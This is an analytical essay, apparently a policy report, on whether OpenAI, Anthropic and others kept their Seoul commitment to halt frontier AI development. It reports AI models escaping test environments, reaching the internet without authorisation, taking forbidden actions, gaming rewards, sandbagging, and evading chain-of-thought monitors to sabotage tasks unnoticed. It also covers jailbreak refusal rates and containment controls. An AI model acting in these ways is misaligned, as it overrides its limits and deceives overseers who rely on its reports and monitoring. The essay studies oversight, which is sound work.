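The evidence for Astra's Critical rating includes both benchmark results and attacks on hardened software. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can build exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. When specialists tried it against a hardened browser and operating system, it found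 new vulnerabilities and turned them into working attacks.

The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is harder to assess. OpenAI had to protect against attackers using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for.

On tests in which people try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI had further protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and staff who look for abusive accounts. But Astra is also more capable of carrying out cyberattacks, so each successful request could do more damage. In the earlier example, a fivefold cut was enough for one of the two invented companies and too little for the other. OpenAI has not published a numerical limit that would show which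 case applies here.

To test for the second danger, OpenAI set traps in a simulated version of the evaluation its models had escaped in July. Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a test built around a past incident is better at detecting a repeat than a new kind of failure.

OpenAI also restricted what most customers could do with the model. It gave the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that the restriction also blocks some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI accepted this drawback, as the halt clause would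 have required if an unrestricted release would have left the risk above the threshold.

The most awkward evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, which reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

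OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. That's a reasonable defence, but monitoring is there for cases where alignment fails, and a misaligned model might try to hide. OpenAI went ahead knowing that its monitoring had become weaker against a model that tries to hide. It deserves credit for publishing the finding, since outsiders would otherwise have had no reason to raise this objection.

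### The September pause

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of misbehaviour by its models. It also set deadlines for publishing future incidents, allowing six business days for cases that were ready to disclose and twelve for those needing a minor investigation, though complex cases could take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed".

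Four days later a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped using these models with tools. This pause was broader than the one in August, when smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

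Early reports suggested a different cause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing on 25 September that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI has since said that the pause began on 20 September and was prompted by the research model. Most likely, the public heard around 25 September about a pause that was already under way.

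OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. It gave no measurable condition for restarting. During the pause it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of protection. On 28 September OpenAI published its proposal for safety documentation during frontier training, with a full safety case as its "aspirational north star". It resumed training three days later.

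The episode also tested OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm or pausing the activity. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. If the alert was of the most serious kind, as unauthorised internet access during training would suggest, the company missed its deadline by about two hours.

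### Measured against the halt clause

The summer measures need separating, because OpenAI restricted work on Astra for one reason and appears to have begun the two-week pause for another.

| | Restrictions on Astra from 7 August | Two-week pause disclosed on 18 August | Pause from 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Possible Critical rating | Hugging Face incident | Research model's internet access |
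| Was a threshold reached? | Possibly; OpenAI confirmed it on 1 September | Probably not when the pause began | OpenAI announced no new crossing |
| State of the safeguards | Not ready | Not ready | Inadequate, then strengthened |
| What stopped? | Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models |

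The cause of the two-week pause is hard to establish because OpenAI described it in different ways. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. It told reporters the same day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused after the incident to harden its training infrastructure.

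The dates support the last explanation. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as OpenAI's use of the past tense suggests, they began no later than 4 August. OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the evening of 6 August. Condon places the first halt even earlier, in July. The finding about Astra may have prolonged the hold on the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, but it probably didn't start the pause.

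This matters for the halt clause because a containment failure shows that a safeguard is worse than the company thought, even if the model's capabilities haven't changed, whereas crossing a capability threshold shows that the model has become more dangerous. In the notation used earlier, the residual risk R(m) was higher than the company had estimated. The July break-in happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so a rule that starts only at that level would not have prevented it.

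A containment failure can still lead to a halt under the Seoul text, but only after the company reassesses the residual risk, finds that it exceeds one of its thresholds, and concludes that nothing will bring it down. OpenAI published no such assessment for either pause. It stopped because its safeguards had failed, without first establishing how much risk remained. Stopping before assessing the remaining risk is the better approach for someone worried about a model loose on the internet.

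The restrictions on Astra are closer to what the signatories intended. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out a Critical rating, without waiting for proof. The "only if" sentence before the halt clause requires this, although the halt clause alone does not.

OpenAI had not finished the controls it wanted, but it was already building them and had them in place for much of its work within weeks. The clause applies only if mitigations "cannot be applied", so on a narrow reading the company was never obliged to stop. If only working safeguards count as mitigations, which is the stricter reading, it had to stop the affected development until its safeguards worked.

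OpenAI paused only part of its Astra work. Some training and evaluation already met the new requirements by 18 August and went ahead, which is compatible with the Seoul text if the controls kept the risk of that work below the threshold. OpenAI published an outline of its new controls along with the possible rating, so a rule requiring only that it specify safeguards might have let the paused work resume almost immediately. Instead, the company kept jobs on hold until they met the controls.

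OpenAI made all the decisions itself. Its framework leaves them to the leadership, but in its four main announcements between 7 August and 3 September the company did not say who had decided to pause or resume, and it did not mention Seoul. OpenAI (2025) had reported on its Seoul commitments before the Paris summit and presented the Preparedness Framework as part of how it was meeting them. A company can keep a promise without citing it, but in August 2026 OpenAI attributed its restraint to its own policy and mentioned no obligation to governments.

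### How much credit OpenAI deserves

The favourable interpretation is that the framework worked. OpenAI tested a model, found that it might have crossed a threshold, stopped work that was insufficiently protected and delayed the release. Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown, and Forlini reported that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing at this level. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay.

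This is convincing for the restrictions on Astra, but less so for the two-week pause and the September pause, because the framework's Critical threshold didn't trigger either of them. OpenAI also had not worked out its safeguards for Critical models before it needed them. If the framework had fully worked as intended, those safeguards would have been ready, and the restrictions might have been shorter or unnecessary.

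A more sceptical interpretation is that OpenAI judged itself throughout, since it chose the threshold, ran the tests, set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. The public learned of the two-week pause when it was apparently over, and of the September pause about five days after it began. Forlini noted on 18 August that the new protocols were difficult to judge because OpenAI had not yet released a full technical account of the Hugging Face incident.

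That account came on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports of their own investigations, which give outsiders independent evidence about the incident. To confirm a pause, outsiders would need other evidence, such as records of which training jobs stopped and when, and what evidence OpenAI had when it restarted them. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Those tests could help outsiders assess the rating, but not whether training had stopped. The evaluators who began working inside the company in November arrived too late to observe either pause.

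None of this is evidence that OpenAI lied about the pauses. Its announcements include facts that a company trying to look good might have left out, such as Astra's ability to evade monitoring. But readers have no way to check OpenAI's account, and even those who trust it cannot tell whether 11 days was enough.

OpenAI may also have had financial reasons to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market flotations. A public pause might reassure investors and politicians after an embarrassing incident, and calling a model dangerously capable can also advertise it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but argued that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. Several people who had led safety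 or ethics work had recently left.

The evidence that OpenAI paused mainly for commercial reasons is circumstantial. The company had a commercial reason to pause, but it had a stronger one to release its best model quickly, and it accepted continuing monitoring costs. The September pause is particularly hard to explain as promotion for Astra, which was already on sale. Whether commercial pressure shortened the pauses matters more than why OpenAI paused, because the halt clause would be just as useful if companies obeyed it to keep their staff. Freedman named market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment internally as reasons to doubt that developers would take enough time.

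### Rewriting the rules during the test

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework, meant to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. The company said the revision would build on and extend the existing document. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) more bluntly called the revision an admission that the document was outdated.

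OpenAI rated and released Astra under the existing definition of Critical, so it did not avoid that rating by moving the threshold, though rewriting the rules while a model is failing them does invite that suspicion. The latest published version of the framework appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025. If so, the version in force in December 2026 is the one OpenAI had called insufficient in August.

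OpenAI's practices have changed faster than its framework. On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives a fuller account. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

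According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the document, OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Models being researched have not finished their safety training, and researchers may run them on a larger scale than any customer would. OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. It continually has its strongest models try to break through the containment so that engineers can find weaknesses first.

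OpenAI gives internal deployment more attention than the Seoul text did. It treats moving a model out of the research environment as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before allowing the move and monitors all use of frontier models afterwards.

The most concrete improvement is a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September the equivalent step took 2.5 hours. Control Room can do this whether or not the researcher who wrote the job included a way to stop it. Output also stops if Control Room fails, and the job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

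These measures make a halt much easier to carry out, but they do not specify how long it should last. OpenAI says it may stop training a model or withhold it if the evidence that it is safe does not meet the required standard. That resembles the "only if" sentence in paragraph IV, but OpenAI still sets the standard and decides whether the evidence meets it.

### What rivals did in the meantime

In August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, Anthropic maintained that its own most capable models would not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, although Axios noted that they had not technically escaped their test environment. Each company relied on its own assessment in deciding whether to pause.

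Axios saw this as a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI. It also observed that both companies were limiting access to some models and delaying others, and that OpenAI had paused some of its work, but that neither was really stopping.

Several industry leaders had called for a slowdown by the time of the second pause, but no other frontier developer appears to have stopped training alongside OpenAI. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI and its rivals signed a White House accord on 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, but the accord reportedly contained no duty to stop.

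OpenAI therefore bore the competitive disadvantage of each pause alone, as company A does when it halts in the earlier two-company example. The disadvantage was probably small by comparison, because a rival that keeps training for 11 days gains 11 days, and Astra reached the market between the two pauses. A year-long halt would be a much harder test. OpenAI promised in a later policy statement to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to argue for a common international approach to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

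## Other models that reached a threshold

OpenAI's 2026 pauses were unusual. When other models reached a threshold, or came close enough that the company could not rule it out, the company usually added safeguards and released them, though it restricted access to a few. No signatory has announced that it abandoned a model for good because it could not control the risk.

The table below leaves out Astra. Companies rarely publish the date they concluded that a model had reached a threshold, so most of the intervals start from an earlier public warning or from the model's first use inside the company.

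| Model | Threshold in question | Company's finding | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google DeepMind's critical level for cyberattacks | "Significant" progress, not yet dangerous | Detailed results a month after release | Release |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | Could not rule it out | Three months after first warning | Release with new safeguards |
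| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's High level for biology | Treated as High as a precaution | One month after a warning | Release with new safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | High | Two months after a warning | Release; critics dispute the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's thresholds for misaligned systems and known weapons | Reached the first, unsure about the second | Six weeks after first internal use | Restricted release |
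| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI's High level for biology and cybersecurity | Treated as High in both | 13 days from preview to general release | Restricted release, then general release |
| Unreleased Claude models, summer 2026 | None announced | Unauthorised actions during tests | Several weeks | Partial pause |
| Model 2, August 2026 | Anthropic's thresholds | Catastrophic risk still low | No release planned | Internal use only |

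### Safeguards first, then release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. It did not know whether the model needed them, but its policy at the time required them unless Anthropic could establish that a model was well below the threshold, which it had not done. When it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 three months earlier, Anthropic already thought its next models might need more protection.

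The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block help with CBRN weapons. They targeted "universal" jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a whole series of dangerous questions, rather than requests for isolated facts. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard is also meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how quickly data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need time to copy them out under this limit.

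The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this traffic, which involved roughly 50,000 people, carried an "internal use" label. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and worried mainly that there might be others like it. Comparing residual risk with a threshold assumes that safeguards are switched on, which was partly false for those eleven months.

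OpenAI also acted before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold. In June 2025 it warned that it expected upcoming models to be rated High in biology. A month later it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product rated High in biology.

The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. But it did worse than the median expert at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and specialists who tried it thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the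 safeguards anyway, reasoning that although each new model had improved only slightly, these improvements could together cross the threshold.

This is a good answer to the "boiling frog" problem. The rating was probably early, since the trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from models of about that date. OpenAI gave the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

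Cybersecurity followed a similar course. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. By then, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the High level. GPT-5.3-Codex reached it in February 2026, and its release led to the SB 53 allegation.

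By summer 2026 OpenAI was relying on its safeguards much more heavily. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the model highly capable on every biology benchmark in its tests, which were run with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that watch the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and limited the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities to trusted users.

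In biology, this built on OpenAI's existing arrangements for specialists. OpenAI had introduced a research model, GPT-Rosalind, in April (*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). A separate programme gives selected institutions more detailed answers on research that could be misused, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and to the general public on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes the limited preview to a request from the US government.

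Google DeepMind's clearest early warning came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tests of the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, according to TIME. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to catch such results. The company put the model online in March 2025 but did not publish the 17 pages of test results until 28 April, after the public had been using it for a month.

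### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a much larger jump. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, because early signs in training had worried it. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect.

In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. The programme was meant to let defenders fix their systems before attackers had anything similar.

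Anthropic's policy did not require this restraint. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The most prominent case of restraint before Astra is therefore evidence that a company will hold a model back when it is worried, but only weak evidence that written thresholds make it do so. A company that relies on its own judgment of the danger can also decide differently next time.

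Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applied to Mythos Preview, as it had to some earlier models, but Anthropic judged the overall risk very low. It found it hard to say with confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and it kept its classifiers on. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

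The threshold for novel weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met it simply by making people more productive, but it didn't think this was the danger the policy was meant to address. In its trials, nobody using Mythos Preview produced a plan for a catastrophic attack that was free of critical flaws. Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording, and did so on 26 May in version 3.3, according to its policy updates.

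The revision is defensible, because a threshold that almost any useful model crosses is no use as a warning. But the company also changed the threshold after a model had arguably crossed it. Mowshowitz now expects every frontier developer to do this if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but thinks companies should need a much stronger justification when a release is pending, and should sometimes accept the drawbacks of following a rule they have come to think is silly.

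The restriction did not keep this level of capability from the public for long. Anthropic later produced two models from the same training run: Fable 5, which it sells with safeguards, and Mythos 5, which runs without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the Mythos line is still limited to vetted organisations, and that export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable until the US government approved its return. It is rare for a government, rather than the developer, to take a frontier model out of use.

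### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, a week after OpenAI began restricting its work on Astra. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, but maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

The argument about misalignment is close to the formula for residual risk. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: what it already knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that shows up only in particular circumstances. For each kind i, it considers the probability p that it exists, the harm H it would do, and the fraction u of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total is

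$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i H_i u_i$$

Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about does little harm, that it would probably have noticed any pervasive misalignment, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from any other kind. It also thinks current models have little ability to reason or act without leaving traces.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He is least convinced by the claim that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from pervasive misalignment it had failed to detect, since a company is unlikely to have guarded against a problem it didn't notice. He also points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's incident. He still considers "low" a reasonable rating for the models of the time.

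The report gives numerical estimates of the risk from biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considered 1 in 50 per decade a high estimate for the chance that a well-resourced group develops and uses a weapon far worse than COVID-19. He thought several of the underlying probabilities were too low, including a 5–20% chance per decade that a group with such a weapon would use it or let it escape. Even an agreed estimate would not determine whether to halt, because Anthropic's thresholds set no probability to compare it with.

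The report also revealed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The "no pause" position needed qualifying two weeks later, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated training tasks) for unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic had also paused outside cyber evaluations and, briefly, its own. It did so because of a series of incidents, reported on 30 July and 4 August, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during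 security tests.

The dates suggest that some of this training was on hold when Anthropic published the Risk Report. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic stopped particular training environments, not the development of its models. But anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have thought only OpenAI had paused anything. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that some high-risk environments were still on hold at the start of September, awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

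No threshold triggered this pause either. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Outside review came too late to affect the decision. METR's *Updates* dates its reviews of two sections of the August report to 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks after publication. Earlier reviews would have been preferable because METR had found a weakness in the previous report. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR had no power to make Anthropic stop on the basis of that conclusion.

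### Alleged breaches of the transparency promises

Almost every complaint that a signatory has broken its Seoul commitments is about what it published and when. The clearest breach has received little attention. The preamble required signatories to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and six still had not done so ten months after the summit. This can be checked without any judgement about risk.

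xAI had only a draft framework out in February 2025 and finished it in August, after releasing Grok 4 in July. Whether a draft was enough is debatable, but the dispute concerns the promise to publish a framework, not the promise to halt.

The best-known allegation concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released the model without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and again in Seoul. It published a six-page document about three weeks after the release and a longer one later that month.

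Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI on 29 August. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside testing, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name its outside testers.

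Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research.

The first request matters most because Google had called the early release a "preview". If a preview that anyone can use doesn't count as deployment, a company can postpone its safety report indefinitely. Google can argue that it kept to the wording of the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for reporting on a model. The parliamentarians have the better case on the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is most useful before people start using the model. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too dangerous to release, and the results Google eventually published suggest that it wasn't.

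OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models were better. This reasoning fits the Seoul definition of frontier AI, but it lets a developer exempt a model by pointing to a stronger one. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but researchers criticised it as too brief.

One of two later complaints about Anthropic, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company broke its own new policy. The policy requires a public discussion of risk when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, and there is evidence that partners were using Mythos Preview well before the system card appeared on 7 April. If they were, the complaint is strong, unless early access for a few customers doesn't count as a release. Seven weeks later, version 3.3 of the policy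 changed the rules for these discussions.

The other complaint is that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute for testing before release, as the Financial Times reported in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had tested Mythos Preview in April, so this may have been a single decision rather than a new policy. Testing by the institute would have been useful because Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in one of Anthropic's simulations, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But paragraph VIII allows a company not to involve outsiders if it reports that it hasn't.

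### Why nobody has shown a breach of the halt clause

To show that a company broke the halt clause, a critic would need evidence that a model's risk was above the company's threshold, that no available safeguard could lower it enough, and that the company went ahead anyway. None of these complaints comes close to showing all three.

In the nearest cases, safeguards existed but were not applied everywhere. Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its contractors, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without protections its framework required. If the missing safeguards left the risk above a threshold, each company would have failed to meet the "only if" sentence in paragraph IV. On a narrow reading, neither would have broken the halt clause, because both could have applied the safeguards.

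Outsiders would also find it hard to detect a breach of the halt clause, because the company holds most of the evidence on residual risk. They can easily see when a model card is late. This difference partly explains why the record contains many alleged breaches of the transparency commitments but none of the halt clause.

### Models that never appeared

Model 2 is the closest example of an abandoned model, but it is a weak example because Anthropic continued to use it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic might have held it back because it was too specialised, too dangerous or likely to speed up competitors.

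Companies have discarded parts of a model's training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, for instance by writing notes to an imagined reviewer. It later restarted part of the training for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because a bug had been teaching the model to misbehave as well as to report misbehaviour. In both cases, going back to an earlier version solved the problem, so the company had no reason to abandon the whole model.

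The lack of a public cancellation means little unless companies would probably announce one. Suppose signatories had abandoned five models over safety and each had a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that nobody outside would have heard of any of them is

$$(1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.33$$

If each had a 90% chance of becoming public, that would fall to 1 in 100,000. The true chance is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. Announcing a cancellation would reveal a dangerous capability to rivals and alarm investors, and a company can quietly merge a failed project into the next one. Anthropic described the February rollback in its 31 August post, six months after it happened.

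There may also have been no halt to announce. Restricting access is itself a mitigation, and a company with a dangerous model can usually find a small group of users, or limit access to its own staff, at a risk it considers acceptable. The halt clause applies only when every such option fails. Mythos Preview and Model 2 both ended up with a restricted set of users, which is the expected result under this rule when a model is too risky to sell openly but too useful to delete.

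No signatory is known to have given up a finished model to keep the promise. This doesn't show that companies would ignore the clause, or that they have never had a model that called for it. Anthropic's Risk Reports make such a case somewhat more likely to become public, because they include models that only its staff use. But the reports cover the models Anthropic has when they are published, so a model it had already deleted could go unmentioned.
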